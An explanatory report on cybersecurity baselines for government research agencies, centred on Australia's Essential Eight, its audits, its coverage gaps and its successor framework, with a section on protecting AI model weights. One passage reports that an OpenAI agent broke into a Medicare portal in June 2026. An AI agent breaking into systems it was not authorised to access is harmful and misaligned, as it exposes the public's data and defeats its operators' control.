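# Mandatory cybersecurity baselines for government research agencies, and whether they would protect AI model weights

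## What is a mandatory security baseline, and why impose one on research agencies?

A mandatory cybersecurity baseline is a minimum set of security measures that every organisation in a given group must have, regardless of its own risk assessment. Governments write baselines mainly for their own ministries and agencies, and often include public research bodies such as geological surveys, weather services and national computing centres. Australia has the Essential Eight and Japan has its Common Standards, while in South Korea the National Intelligence Service supervises the security of state institutes. Most of the measures are routine, such as software updates, backups, strong log-ins and tight limits on administrator accounts.

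The alternative is risk-based security, in which each organisation works out what it holds, who might want it and how much harm a loss would do, and then picks its own measures. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote for federal agencies, also distinguishes between starting from a predefined set of measures and generating one's own. In practice, agencies combine the two. NIST offers three baselines, for systems where a security failure would do low, moderate or high harm. An agency chooses by its worst case, so a system with no secrets still counts as high-impact if an outage would be disastrous. The agency then tailors the baseline and may drop a measure that makes no sense for the system, but it has to record why and a responsible official has to approve the reason.

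Security specialists often favour the risk-based approach, even those who write baselines. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency behind the Essential Eight, told the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) in 2018 that it preferred mature risk management to compliance programmes. It argued that a required measure is sometimes impracticable or creates risks of its own, and that a different measure would work about as well. But a case in the same audit is a good argument for baselines. In July 2016 ASD found that Geoscience Australia, the national geological agency, did not meet the mandatory measures. The chief executive accepted the risks, and the agency planned no further action until 2017. Geoscience Australia provides tsunami warnings and monitors bushfires, and the people an outage would harm had no say in accepting those risks. A baseline removes some or all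 of an agency's discretion to accept such risks on their behalf.

### The 48-hour rule

A control is a specific security measure, such as a rule that an agency must install critical patches within 48 hours. A patch is a software update that closes a security hole. Attackers can also learn of the hole from the patch's release, so agencies need to install the patch before attackers exploit the hole. The Australian Signals Directorate (2023) tightened its version of the rule after assessing how quickly, on average, attackers exploit new flaws. The 48-hour limit previously applied only when a working exploit existed, but it now also applies when the vendor rates the flaw critical.

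The 48-hour patching limit applies to fewer systems at the lower maturity levels than at the top one. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017, revised several times since) has levels from Zero to Three. At Levels One and Two, the limit covers online services and the operating systems of internet-facing servers and network devices, while agencies have a month to patch the operating systems of ordinary workstations. Level Three extends the 48-hour limit to critical flaws in workstation operating systems, drivers and firmware. ASD used to ask for workstation patches within two weeks at Level Two, but relaxed that limit in 2023 to offset the extra work created by other new requirements. So the numbers in a baseline are based partly on evidence about attackers and partly on a guess about how much work agencies can handle.

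Sometimes an agency cannot comply because the vendor has issued no patch, or because the patch may break something the agency needs. It can then use a compensating control, a substitute that gives equivalent protection. For an unpatched server, this might be a firewall rule that blocks access to the flawed service, or switching the flawed feature off. NIST asks for a written rationale and formal acceptance of the remaining risk, and it rules out substitutes whose real purpose is to avoid the requirement.

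"Equivalent" can be interpreted loosely, though. When no patch was available, the Australian manual in force in 2018 let agencies choose any one of several options, ranging from disabling the vulnerable function to monitoring logs for signs of an attack. Monitoring is much weaker protection than removing the vulnerability. Under the maturity model, an agency with documented and approved exceptions can also still pass at a given level. An agency may therefore be fully compliant while machines on its network have known, unfixed vulnerabilities.

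The cheapest way to check whether an agency has complied is self-assessment, in which the agency grades itself and reports the grade. In July 2017 the National Archives of Australia reported full compliance with the four strategies then mandatory, including patching operating systems. The Australian National Audit Office found that the Archives had installed fewer than 20 per cent of critical operating-system patches across its servers within 48 hours. Some servers ran systems so old that the vendor no longer issued patches. The auditors did not attribute the inaccurate report to carelessness alone. Agencies had no common test plan for grading themselves, and the Archives could not produce the evidence behind its answer. The other two bodies in the audit had graded themselves accurately.

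The British government also came to doubt self-assessment. Vincent Devine of the Cabinet Office told MPs that the government had been "probably unrealistic in relying upon self-assessment" by departments, Computer Weekly reported. It introduced independent assessments in April 2023.

In an external audit, someone outside the agency asks for evidence that it meets the baseline. To check the 48-hour rule, the auditor compares the date the vendor released each patch with the date each server received it. Reading the agency's patching policy is not enough, because servers can be months behind even when the policy is excellent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight assessment process guide* therefore gives assessors methods for checking both that a control exists and that it works. At two of the three bodies in the 2018 audit, staff had no procedure for confirming that a patch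 had installed.

A penetration test goes further. Testers attack the agency's systems with its permission, using the methods of a real intruder. In the running example, they would scan for a server that still lacks a critical patch, break in and see how far into the network they could get. They may well find a machine the agency forgot it owned, which no patching report would list. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because it shows only that those testers could not break in within a week or two, and a foreign intelligence service has more time.

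### Why governments want a common floor

Public bodies share networks, log-in systems and data, so an intruder who gets into the weakest of them can often reach the others. The University of Toronto's *Windows 10 End of Life* warns laboratories of the same risk on a smaller scale, since attackers can easily break into an old, unsupported machine and use it to reach other research systems. An agency that counts only its own likely losses will spend less on security than its neighbours need it to. This is probably the strongest reason for a mandatory baseline, because better risk assessment inside each agency would not remove the problem.

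Another reason to impose a baseline is that governments don't have enough experienced people to choose measures that fit each agency's risks. More than half the posts in several British departments' security teams were vacant in 2023–24, according to the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025). Across the British government, one in three cybersecurity posts was vacant or filled by temporary staff, according to the auditors' *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly*. The Australian auditors found that all three bodies they examined kept losing experienced security chiefs, which in their view made a systematic approach more important than any individual's. With a fixed list, a thinly staffed agency doesn't have to choose its measures, but it still has to carry them out. NIST built its baselines on the assumption that an organisation has the people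 and equipment to do this, and concedes that this may not hold for small bodies.

A common baseline also lets central government add up agencies' results, which it cannot do if every agency follows its own list. In 2016–17, 60.2 per cent of the Australian bodies under the mandate reported that they met the four mandatory strategies. That figure has all the weaknesses of self-assessment, but it gives ministers and Parliament something to ask about. Where no one has collected such information, central government may not know how vulnerable its systems are, as was the case with the 228 or more outdated "legacy" systems the British government was running in March 2024.

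### Why research bodies fit it badly

Most baselines are written for an office where staff use standard computers and software behind a clear boundary between inside and outside. A research institute has all of that, but it also has much that doesn't fit this description.

A research agency's work depends on giving outsiders access. In *CISAF*, a method for assessing risk in research computing, Liang, Mirkovic and Kocoloski (2025) point out that scientific facilities exist to share data and machines across institutions and countries, whereas traditional security starts from restriction. The service their own research testbed, SPHERE, provides is to give registered outside users full administrator rights over the machines they borrow. Under almost every baseline, an organisation should give such rights to as few people as possible. Visiting researchers raise a milder version of the problem,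 since they bring their own laptops, answer to another employer and may leave before anyone reviews their accounts. Limited funding makes these problems worse. Liang and colleagues describe small technical teams on short grants, with little time for monitoring and sometimes little knowledge of it.

Scientific instruments cause a different problem. A spectrometer may last for decades, much longer than the operating system on the computer that controls it. UW–Madison's *Accommodations for EOL'd Operating Systems* describes this problem in the university's chemistry department. University policy bars computers with unpatched vulnerabilities from the campus network, but the software or drivers for several instruments often fail on newer systems, and the department can replace the instruments only as money allows. The usual solution is a compensating control. The University of Toronto tells its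 laboratories to upgrade such machines, buy extended security updates for a limited time, or disconnect the machines from the internet and from other devices. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, sorts instruments by how current their software is and by how people use them over the network, such as fetching data files or operating the device remotely. For some combinations, the laboratory wants the instrument on a private subnet behind a guarded gateway.

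The large Linux clusters on which scientists run simulations and train AI models differ even more from office computers. NIST reports in its 2024 guide to high-performance computing security that users may value security only if it does not slow the machine down. Many sites do not put conventional firewalls in front of the servers that move data in and out, because a firewall would slow the traffic. Several groups from different organisations may share one machine, each under its own rules.

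The software is the hardest part, because users write much of it themselves and change and recompile it all the time. One data-mining package that NIST cites depends on 150 other pieces of software. Nobody routinely publishes security flaws in this kind of code, and its users generally care more about fixing slowdowns than weaknesses. The 48-hour limit runs from the day a vendor releases a patch for a flaw that the vendor has rated critical or that attackers can already exploit. A program that a doctoral student wrote has no vendor, so the limit never starts to run, and the agency can comply fully without fixing flaws in the program. Another common control lets a computer run only programs on an approved list, which is hard to apply where people frequently write new ones. Some Essential Eight controls, such as those on Microsoft Office macros, have little relevance to a Linux cluster. ASD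 notes that it did not design the eight for operational technology, meaning computers that run physical equipment.

University security offices know compliance work, and a project that holds medical records can usually find existing policies to borrow. Large scientific projects that span several institutions mostly can't find policies that suit them, according to *Trusted CI Experiences in Cybersecurity and Service to Open Science* (2019), which draws on the work of a centre that advises US science projects on security.

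This misfit is partly real and partly an excuse. A research agency also runs email, payroll and web servers, and the ordinary rules fit those well. NIST notes that even on a supercomputer, the nodes through which users log in behave much like business servers, and general security tools can protect them. Geoscience Australia took between 7 and 30 days to install most critical patches. The auditors pointed to thin investment and to a "culture of scientific independence" that the agency had allowed to override security. They did not blame exotic equipment.

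Patient work can ease the real conflicts between a uniform baseline and research computing. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026), from NIST, NASA, universities and several US national laboratories, started from NIST's moderate baseline and adapted 60 controls to supercomputers, with guidance that accounts for performance. That is a lot of adjustment for rules meant to be general, but it suggests that a research cluster can operate under a uniform baseline.

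### Whom the rule binds

A baseline applies to a class of organisations defined by law. In Australia, non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which are legally part of the Commonwealth, must assess themselves every year. The mandate does not bind corporate Commonwealth entities, which are separate legal persons. Two institutes with the same funder, the same kind of cluster and the same visitors could be equally attractive to attackers, yet only one would have to comply. Arm's-length status often exists to stop ministers from directing a laboratory's daily work, but it can also exempt the laboratory from compulsory security rules, which tend to come through the same chain of command.

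The United States ties the duty to the computer system instead. Any information system that an agency runs, or that a contractor or other organisation runs on its behalf, counts as federal and must meet the minimum controls. National security systems have separate rules. This definition covers work done under contract, but leaves open whether the controls apply to systems that a laboratory runs for its own purposes. The first question for any institute is therefore whether the baseline applies to it at all.

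### Model weights

Some of these institutes train AI models or keep copies of them. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They are stored in ordinary files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model without paying to train it. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft, and restoring a backup does not undo it. Liang and colleagues rank a leak of experimental data as more serious than its loss or corruption for the same reason, since stolen data can be misused indefinitely. Guo and colleagues cite the protection of AI models as a reason to secure supercomputers.

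Meeting a baseline in full does not guarantee that a research agency could keep model weights from a capable state, which has skilled people working full time, can wait for months and may recruit an insider. ASD writes that even the highest level of its maturity model will not stop attackers who are willing and able to invest enough time, money and effort. NIST's baselines do not cover insiders or advanced persistent threats, which are well-resourced intruders who stay in a network for a long time, and NIST advises agencies that face either to add further controls. RAND, an American research organisation, grades protection of model weights from SL1 to SL5 by the strongest attacker it should stop. It is harder to say how far short of the upper levels a compliant agency would fall, or whether a well-maintained baseline would at least make theft slower and easier to detect.

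## What does Australia require, and which research bodies are bound?

Australia's baseline is a set of eight strategies that the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) picked from a longer list as the most effective. ASD designed them for internet-connected office networks. An intruder on such a network typically gets in through a software flaw or a stolen password, runs malicious code, takes over an administrator's account, and then copies or destroys data. Each strategy blocks one or more of these steps. ASD's maturity model sets out what an organisation must do at Levels One, Two and Three, and government policy makes Level Two compulsory for part of the public sector.

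### The eight strategies

Many intrusions start with a known flaw in an application that the victim has not patched. Besides the 48-hour limit for online services, the Australian Signals Directorate sets a two-week limit at Level One for patching programs that open files and pages from unknown sources, such as office software, web browsers, email clients and PDF readers. Agencies must also run an automated search for devices at least once a fortnight and scan their online services for missing patches every day. Level Two adds a one-month limit for all other applications, which include most commercial scientific software. An agency at Level Two can still keep an analysis package whose vendor has gone out of business, but Level Three requires it to remove all unsupported applications.

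Patching operating systems closes security flaws in the software that applications run on. Such a flaw can let an intruder directly into a server, or turn limited access to a machine into full control. Besides meeting the time limits, agencies at every level must replace operating systems that vendors no longer support. The old computer attached to a spectrometer breaks this rule, and an agency that wants to keep it needs a documented exception. At Level Three, agencies must run the latest release of an operating system or the one before it.

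Attackers also commonly get in with stolen passwords. Multi-factor authentication makes this harder by requiring something besides the password, like a code from a phone or a physical security key. At Level One, staff need it for online services that hold sensitive data, and a phone code is enough. However, an attacker can collect both the password and the code on a fake log-in page and use them on the real site within seconds. Level Two therefore requires phishing-resistant authentication, usually a security key or passkey that works only with the genuine site, and extends the requirement to the agency's own systems. Level Three adds data repositories, so an agency at Level Two need not require a separate second factor for access to its research data store.

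Two strategies deal with documents and web pages that carry malicious code. The first restricts Microsoft Office macros, which are small programs inside documents. An attacker can hide a malicious macro in a fake conference invitation, for example, and it runs if the recipient opens the file and enables it. Agencies have to turn macros off for anyone without a demonstrated business need, and block them for everyone in files from the internet. At Level Two they must also stop macros from calling Windows functions directly, which macros commonly do to load more malware. Level Three allows only macros that run in an isolated environment, sit in a controlled folder or carry a trusted publisher's digital signature.

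User application hardening means turning off features that attackers abuse and most users do not need. At Level One, agencies remove or disable Internet Explorer 11 and stop browsers from processing Java or advertisements from the internet. At Level Two, they also prevent Office from starting other programs or creating executable files, which limits the damage if someone opens a malicious document. They must centrally log activity in PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool that intruders favor because it is already on the machine.

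If malicious code gets through, application control can still stop it from running. The agency draws up a list of approved programs, scripts and installers, and its computers block everything else. At Level One this applies only to workstations, and only to the folders where downloads and temporary files are usually saved. Level Two extends it to every folder and to internet-facing servers. Agencies must also block the legitimate programs that Microsoft lists as open to misuse.

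Servers that don't face the internet come under application control only at Level Three. The compute nodes in a cluster usually sit behind log-in servers and don't face the internet, so at Level Two researchers can probably keep compiling and running their own code on them without asking anyone. Application control still applies to their office workstations and the log-in servers at Level Two.

An intruder who takes over an ordinary account can do only what its owner could do, so they usually look for an administrator account next. To restrict administrative privileges, agencies check each request for such access, give administrators a separate account for administrative work, and generally keep those accounts off email and the web. At Level Two, administrator access lapses after 12 months unless someone revalidates it, and after 45 days without use. These limits suit a research institute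 with many visiting scientists. The general rule that administrators should have no more access than their duties require appears only at Level Three. At that level, agencies also grant administrator rights just in time, for a particular task, which leaves fewer powerful accounts to steal.

Regular backups let an agency recover if the other strategies fail and an intruder deletes its files or encrypts them for ransom. Agencies have to practise restoring files from them. Intruders also target the backups, so at Level One ordinary accounts cannot change or delete them, and at Level Two most administrator accounts can't either.

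From Level Two, ASD also requires logging under several of the strategies. Agencies must collect logs centrally, protect them from tampering, analyse those from internet-facing servers "in a timely manner" and report incidents to ASD. They don't have to analyse logs from workstations and internal servers until Level Three. An agency can therefore meet Level Two without checking those logs for signs of an intruder who has got past its internet-facing servers.

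### Maturity levels and the weakest strategy

Each level is meant to defend against a different kind of attacker. Level One covers opportunists who use widely available tools and will take any victim. They might scan the internet for servers with a known flaw, or try passwords stolen from another site. Level Two attackers put more time into a target and into their tools. They write convincing phishing messages and get around weak multi-factor authentication, but are still fairly careful about how much they spend on one victim.

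Level Three is meant to counter attackers who adapt to the defences they meet and rely much less on public tools. They may, for example, steal the token that a website gives a user's browser after log-in so that the user need not log in again on every page. The token lets the attacker impersonate the user without authenticating. Once inside, these attackers collect administrator credentials, move to other parts of the network and hide evidence of their activity.

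An organisation that does not reach Level One is at Level Zero. ASD dropped this rating for a time, then restored it in 2021. Its cyber security centre explained that "data points are often lost" without it, according to iTnews' *ACSC reinstates level zero maturity rating in Essential Eight*.

ASD tells organisations to choose a level based on the methods they want to stop, not the groups they expect to face, because a group with advanced methods may still use simple ones if they are good enough. A foreign intelligence service may not need advanced methods to get into an agency at Level Zero. A higher level forces it to commit more resources and perhaps use tools it would rather save, but even Level Three will not stop an attacker willing to do so.

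An agency gets a level for each strategy, and its overall level is the lowest of these. For example, an agency at Level Three on seven strategies and Level One on multi-factor authentication is at Level One overall. The low score makes some sense, because although this agency patches within two days and watches its administrators closely, its staff still log in with codes that a fake page can capture. Anyone who captures a code can open whatever that employee can open, and fast patching doesn't prevent this.

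The scoring also gives an agency at Level One on all eight strategies the same overall level as the agency in the example, although the first agency is far easier to attack. A minister who sees only the overall level can tell that an agency has at least one gap, but not how many gaps there are or how good the rest of the defences are. ASD advises organisations to bring all eight strategies to the same level before taking any of them higher, because the strategies complement each other. The agency in the example did not spend its money in that order.

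### From four strategies to eight

The Australian government made four of these strategies compulsory in 2013: application control, patching applications, patching operating systems and restricting administrative privileges. Officials called them the Top Four, and the National Archives wrongly reported having them in place in 2017. Multi-factor authentication was not among them, so an agency could comply in full and still let in anyone with a stolen password.

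In 2021 the Attorney-General's Department recommended making all of the Essential Eight compulsory for the 98 non-corporate Commonwealth entities that then existed, and the government's security committee endorsed the idea. iTnews reported that the recommendation followed years of audits that found poor compliance with the Top Four. That was a reason to enforce those four measures better, but adding the other four still made sense because the gap around passwords was no less dangerous.

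The Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), a government policy that the Department of Home Affairs now runs, sets this requirement. It also covers matters such as security clearances and the protection of buildings. The bodies under the mandate have had to reach Level Two on all eight strategies since 1 July 2022, the date given in the security vendor Cybernion's guide for Commonwealth entities. They must also consider whether the threats they face warrant Level Three. An agency that foreign intelligence services are likely to target may well need Level Three, but it makes that decision itself, and a baseline is supposed to limit such discretion.

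The Australian Signals Directorate made Level Two considerably harder in November 2023. The March 2023 edition of its *Essential Eight Maturity Model to ISM Mapping* (2019) listed three Level Two requirements for application control: cover workstations and internet-facing servers, allow only approved programs, and log what the computers run or block. The present model has fourteen. Some of them split an old requirement in two, but agencies now also have to use Microsoft's blocklist, review their own rules at least once a year, store the logs centrally, and analyse and report what they find. Virtuelle Group's *Key Takeaways*, a technology vendor's guide, describes the November 2023 update as the most significant in the framework's history, and points to faster patching and phishing-resistant authentication. However, the update relaxed the deadline for workstation patches.

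The PSPF sets the level agencies must reach, and ASD decides what that level requires. When ASD revised Level Two in November 2023, agencies' obligations grew without any change to the PSPF, and an agency that had met the level could fall short with the same network. ASD can therefore respond quickly when attackers change their methods, but compliance figures from before and after a revision are hard to compare. In 2025, 22 per cent of entities reached overall Level Two, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2026).

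Home Affairs reissues the PSPF every year. The July 2025 release introduced zero trust, the principle that a network should check each user and device afresh instead of trusting those already inside. *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated*, a summary by the law firm Mallesons, also mentions new material on AI, tracking technology assets and encryption that could withstand quantum computers. The current release, dated 1 July 2026, adds planning for the move to such encryption, training in the use of AI, and obligations for staff who work on their own devices, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Release 2026 now available* (2026). The rule on personal devices could affect research agencies more than most other agencies because of their visitors.

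These releases added duties alongside the Essential Eight but did not change its place in the policy. In 2026, *Parliament House Falls Short on Essential Eight*, a report on an audit in the trade publication IDM, still gave Level Two as the requirement for non-corporate entities.

### Which research bodies must comply

The PSPF is mandatory for non-corporate Commonwealth entities. For corporate entities, which are separate legal persons, Mallesons explain that it is only "better practice", so the government encourages them to comply but does not require it.

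The Department of Finance's *Flipchart of PGPA Act Commonwealth entities and companies* (2026) is the official list of bodies governed by the Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act (PGPA Act). On 1 July 2026 it had 106 non-corporate entities, 74 corporate entities and 17 companies. The main scientific bodies include both non-corporate and corporate entities.

| Body | Field | Legal form | Essential Eight at Level Two |
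|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO) | Most branches of science | Corporate | Encouraged |
| Australian Nuclear Science and Technology Organisation (ANSTO) | Nuclear science | Corporate | Encouraged |
| Australian Institute of Marine Science | Tropical seas and reefs | Corporate | Encouraged |
| Geoscience Australia | Geology and mapping | Non-corporate | Mandatory |
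| Bureau of Meteorology | Weather and climate | Non-corporate | Mandatory |
| Defence Science and Technology Group | Military research | Part of the Department of Defence | Mandatory, through the department |

The defence science group has no separate entry on the list. It is part of the Department of Defence, a non-corporate entity whose obligations cover it.

CSIRO, the national science agency and by far the largest of the civilian bodies in the table, is therefore outside the mandate. So is ANSTO, which operates the country's only nuclear reactor. The small agency that regulates radiation safety has to comply because it is non-corporate. This division would be hard to defend on security grounds. Corporate bodies can adopt the Essential Eight voluntarily, and some may be better protected than the agencies under the mandate, but CSIRO would not breach the PSPF if it chose not to meet Level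 Two.

Universities are even further outside the baseline. The Department of Finance's *PGPA Act Flipchart and List* includes the Australian National University as a corporate entity. State laws established most other universities, and the list shows that a body not on it is not a Commonwealth entity or company. The baseline therefore misses much publicly funded research, including most of what university laboratories do with Commonwealth grants. The two main bodies that award those grants, the Australian Research Council and the National Health and Medical Research Council, are non-corporate and have to comply themselves.

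The government could extend the requirements to the corporate research bodies without changing their legal form. It already requires CSIRO, ANSTO and the Australian Institute of Marine Science to follow the Commonwealth Procurement Rules, just as departments do. Section 22 of the Act also lets the finance minister order corporate entities to follow a government policy. The Department of Finance identifies the few bodies that are wholly or partly exempt from such orders. These include the Australian National University and the two public broadcasters, but not the three science agencies. A minister can also ask for better security in the statement of expectations that the government sends to a body like CSIRO, although such a request is weaker than a mandate.

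The secretary of Home Affairs can also issue protective security directions, which order the heads of entities to deal with a particular risk. The secretary must first take advice from the government's technical authorities, and the entities must obey. The Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* covers nine directions from April 2023 to February 2026. Several restrict or ban products, including TikTok, Kaspersky's security software and the services of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Others order agencies to inventory their technology or to repair a particular make of network equipment. According to the department's summaries, none of them extends the Essential Eight mandate to corporate entities.

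A later direction, 002-2026, came out of an AI incident. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare portal, the first Australian government system known to have been breached by an AI. Government departments were then ordered to replace old systems faster, starting with the most important, according to The Queenslander's *AI breach prompts leaders to hit refresh on old tech* (2026). iTnews' *Home Affairs orders gov-wide 'legacy' system stocktake within six months* reports that they have six months to take stock of their legacy systems. The direction, which the Department of Home Affairs lists under AI-enabled risks, requires entities to reduce the risks from vulnerable legacy technology. It also addresses a specific weakness, and its published summary does not mention any change to who must meet Level Two.

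The government's wider response to advanced AI is to insist on existing security basics. In a 2026 policy advisory, the Department of Home Affairs warns of a "vulnerability storm" because advanced AI makes known flaws, old systems and poor maintenance more dangerous. It describes cybersecurity fundamentals as the Commonwealth's most effective defence. This is sensible for known flaws, since an attacker with AI agents can find more unpatched servers, and find them faster. Patching does much less against flaws that an AI system discovers before the vendor does, because no patch exists yet.

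### ASD Essentials

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) is replacing the Essential Eight. It announced a successor in June 2026, and iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years* reported that the old framework would be retired within two years. ASD published the new framework, ASD Essentials, on 15 October 2026. It has separate chapters for different types of technology, and ASD's *ASD Essentials* describes the first three. The enterprise IT chapter builds on the Essential Eight. The second chapter covers operational technology, which the Essential Eight was not designed for. The third is for organisations that rent all their computing as cloud services.

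This fits research bodies better than a single list for office networks, though not perfectly. Parts of a nuclear reactor or a research ship belong under operational technology. But a Linux cluster on which scientists write their own programs doesn't clearly fit any of the three headings, because it isn't a typical office system, it controls no machinery, and if the institute owns it, it isn't rented computing.

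Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026) explains that each chapter is organised into principles, actions and domains. Principles are the outcomes an organisation should achieve. Actions are the steps towards those outcomes, and ASD has matched many of them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' known techniques. Domains are groups of business functions and equipment that carry similar risks. Under the Essential Eight, an agency was supposed to apply the same measures across its network, but the new framework gives it more freedom to choose how it reaches an outcome and which parts of its operations to strengthen first.

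Organisations will also get a separate maturity rating for each area instead of one overall level. A research institute might rate its payroll system, its instruments and its cluster separately. If the agency with seven strong strategies and weak log-ins were such an institute, its managers could see which area had the problem. But intruders move between parts of a network, so a cluster with a good rating is still at risk if someone can reach it from a badly protected office computer. Ministers will also lose the single overall figure, which was crude but easy to ask about.

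The Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD Essentials* series lists a publication on AI among its overview documents. ASD presents the publication as a way to consider AI-enabled systems within an organisation's existing technology. AI is therefore a topic that runs across the framework and, unlike the cloud, has no chapter of its own.

Legal obligations have not yet changed, and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) tells organisations to keep meeting them until regulators announce changes. ASD will maintain both frameworks during the transition. Geoscience Australia therefore still has to reach Level Two of the Essential Eight, even if it has already started to reorganise its security around the new chapters. The new framework also does not extend the requirements to corporate entities, because the PSPF and the law behind it determine who has to follow ASD's technical guidance.

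The sharpest criticism so far has come from the Australian Computer Society, the professional body for the country's IT workers, which complained that the new rules depend on judgement that nobody has defined. Its chief executive, Prins Ralston, said the question under the Essential Eight was whether an organisation had ticked the box, whereas now it is whether its security works. He thought that was a better question, but one that needs a competent person to answer it. Information Age, which the society publishes, reports that Australia has just over 400 assessors registered under the government's scheme, and that they work mainly for government and large companies. The society has some interest in the matter, since Ralston's remedy is more people with recognised certifications.

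Ralston presents the shortage of assessors as mostly a problem for small firms, and government agencies are better placed, but the point about judgement applies fully to them. The National Archives misreported its patching even under rules that set a deadline in hours. Agencies that grade themselves against an outcome, such as keeping a system adequately protected, have much more room to reach different answers from the same facts. ASD has published an assessment guide for the new framework, and how consistently agencies grade themselves will depend heavily on how exact that guide is.

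But the old framework also required judgement. ASD has not set a time limit for "timely" log analysis, and agencies decide which exceptions to approve and whether a substitute measure is good enough. A research institute with unusual equipment already relies on such decisions routinely. Under the new framework, it would lose the fixed requirements around them, such as the 48-hour limit, which an auditor can check against a date in a log.

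## What have Australia's auditors found?

The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), which audits government bodies for Parliament, has checked their cybersecurity since 2013–14. Most of the bodies it examined did not have all the mandatory measures in place, though some of these had reported that they did. Agencies also report low compliance when they grade themselves in a yearly survey by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD).

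### How an audit works

The Australian National Audit Office does not choose agencies at random. In 2018 it picked the Treasury, the National Archives and Geoscience Australia because they held sensitive information. The pass rate in its audits is therefore not an estimate for the whole government. If anything, one would expect agencies with sensitive information to be better protected than the rest.

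The auditors publish their questions in advance. ANAO's *Management of cyber security in the Department of Parliamentary Services*, a recent audit of the department that runs Parliament's computer network, lists three: whether the department has assessed its main risks properly, has suitable controls, and has good reason to think those controls work.

The auditors then look for evidence. In 2018 they divided each mandatory strategy into the individual controls in ASD's security manual, scored each agency on every control and combined the scores. They also drew samples, for example to check whether administrator accounts matched their owners' duties. The audit of the three agencies cost about A$440,000.

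The auditors also examine ordinary IT management, mainly who can log in to which systems and how the agency approves changes to them. An agency that does this well and has all the mandatory strategies counts as "cyber resilient". One with good IT management but gaps in the strategies is "internally resilient", meaning it has adequate protection against misuse by its own staff but not against attacks by outsiders. An agency that falls short on both is "vulnerable".

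Each agency gets a private technical paper with the details, and Parliament gets a public report with recommendations and the agency's reply. Agencies nearly always agree to the recommendations. The ANAO cannot order an agency to carry them out or fine it for ignoring them. The main pressure to comply comes from publicity and from Parliament's Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit, which reviews the ANAO's reports and can question officials in public.

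### Four audits, 2014 to 2018

The first audit, in 2014, covered seven bodies, including the tax office and the foreign affairs department. None had put in place all of the Top Four strategies, which the government had made compulsory the year before. That October, the committee questioned the tax office, the Department of Human Services and the customs service, and all three promised to comply during 2016. When the auditors went back, only Human Services had kept its promise. Of the other two, one now expected to comply by November 2017 and one could not give a date.

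In 2016 the ANAO reported on the federal police, the financial intelligence agency AUSTRAC, and the agriculture and industry departments. All four told the auditors at the start that they complied, but the auditors found that only AUSTRAC and the agriculture department did.

The Treasury was the only one of the three bodies in the 2018 audit to pass. It was not fully compliant when it assessed itself in July 2017, but finished the missing work in February 2018, while the auditors were still testing. Its pass brought the total to four compliant bodies out of 14.

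Agencies' own reports were more favourable than the audits. The share of non-corporate entities that reported full compliance rose from 48.4 per cent in 2014–15 to 60.2 per cent in 2016–17. The audits covered a different group of agencies, so the gap between the two sets of figures does not measure how much agencies overstated their compliance. But three of the agencies the ANAO examined in 2016 and 2018 had wrongly reported full compliance, and none had wrongly reported non-compliance.

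Some of these errors were honest mistakes. The National Archives had application control on its desktops and laptops but not on its servers. ASD's manual required it in a "standard operating environment", and the Archives thought this didn't apply to its servers because they had no such environment. The Archives told the auditors it now understood the rule.

ASD had also published two sets of criteria that did not match: a manual that agencies had to follow and a simpler maturity model, released in 2017, that many would naturally have turned to instead. For application control, an agency could reach the model's Level Three, the recommended target at the time, with only one of the manual's five mandatory controls and one optional control. It could leave out, for example, the rule that users must not be able to switch the protection off. Australian National Audit Office staff warned that agencies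 relying on the model might overstate their compliance. ASD acknowledged the mismatch and said it was working on a fix.

The parliamentary committee wanted much stricter rules, and made ten recommendations in October 2017. It said that every non-corporate entity should have the Top Four in place by June 2018. It also asked the government to make all of the Essential Eight compulsory by then for every entity under the Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act. That would have covered CSIRO and ANSTO, which the 2022 mandate left out. The ANAO found that by April 2019 the government had carried out five of the ten recommendations and parts of two others.

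### Geoscience Australia

Geoscience Australia had implemented none of the Top Four when the Australian National Audit Office tested it, even though ASD had warned it in 2016. Instead of application control, it used other restrictions to stop staff installing unauthorised programs on their desktops. The auditors considered these only just adequate for ordinary users and inadequate for system administrators. The agency gave high priority to letting scientists run whatever applications their work needed, and little to the effect on security. The auditors were referring to this when they criticised its culture of scientific independence.

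Application control does conflict with research, but Geoscience Australia's culture is a weaker explanation for its other failures. DXC Technology ran the agency's IT under a contract that required critical patches within 48 hours. Most came days or weeks late, and the agency never installed some of them. Scientists may object to a patch that breaks an old analysis program, but that doesn't explain most of the delay. The auditors also held Geoscience Australia responsible for overseeing the contractor.

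The agency also had a limited view of who was using administrator accounts, and what those users did, on application servers that did not run Windows. It had written rules on access to databases and operating systems but did not enforce them effectively. The auditors therefore rated it "vulnerable", while they rated the National Archives, which also failed the Top Four, "internally resilient".

Geoscience Australia did better than the Treasury and the Archives on two measures that were not yet compulsory. It required administrators of its critical cloud systems to use multi-factor authentication, while the other two agencies did not require it of administrators. It also restored its backups to a test system every month, while the other two relied on staff requests for lost files to test theirs.

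The agency's honest self-assessment made little difference. Agencies that admitted problems were treated much like those that hid them, because self-assessments were not public and ASD did not use them to decide which agencies to follow up.

The auditors blamed past underinvestment on the agency's "modest understanding" of its role in coordinating and reporting on national disasters. An agency that sees itself as a scientific institute will probably treat an outage as lost research time, even if emergency services depend on its data.

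Geoscience Australia, by then under a new leadership team, accepted the findings. It told the auditors that it had hired a senior consultant, set up a security working group and written an action plan. It aimed to have application control on its critical systems by late 2018. The ANAO's later cybersecurity audits, in 2019, 2021, 2024 and 2026, examined other bodies, and ASD's survey does not name the agencies that answer it, so neither source shows whether the plan worked.

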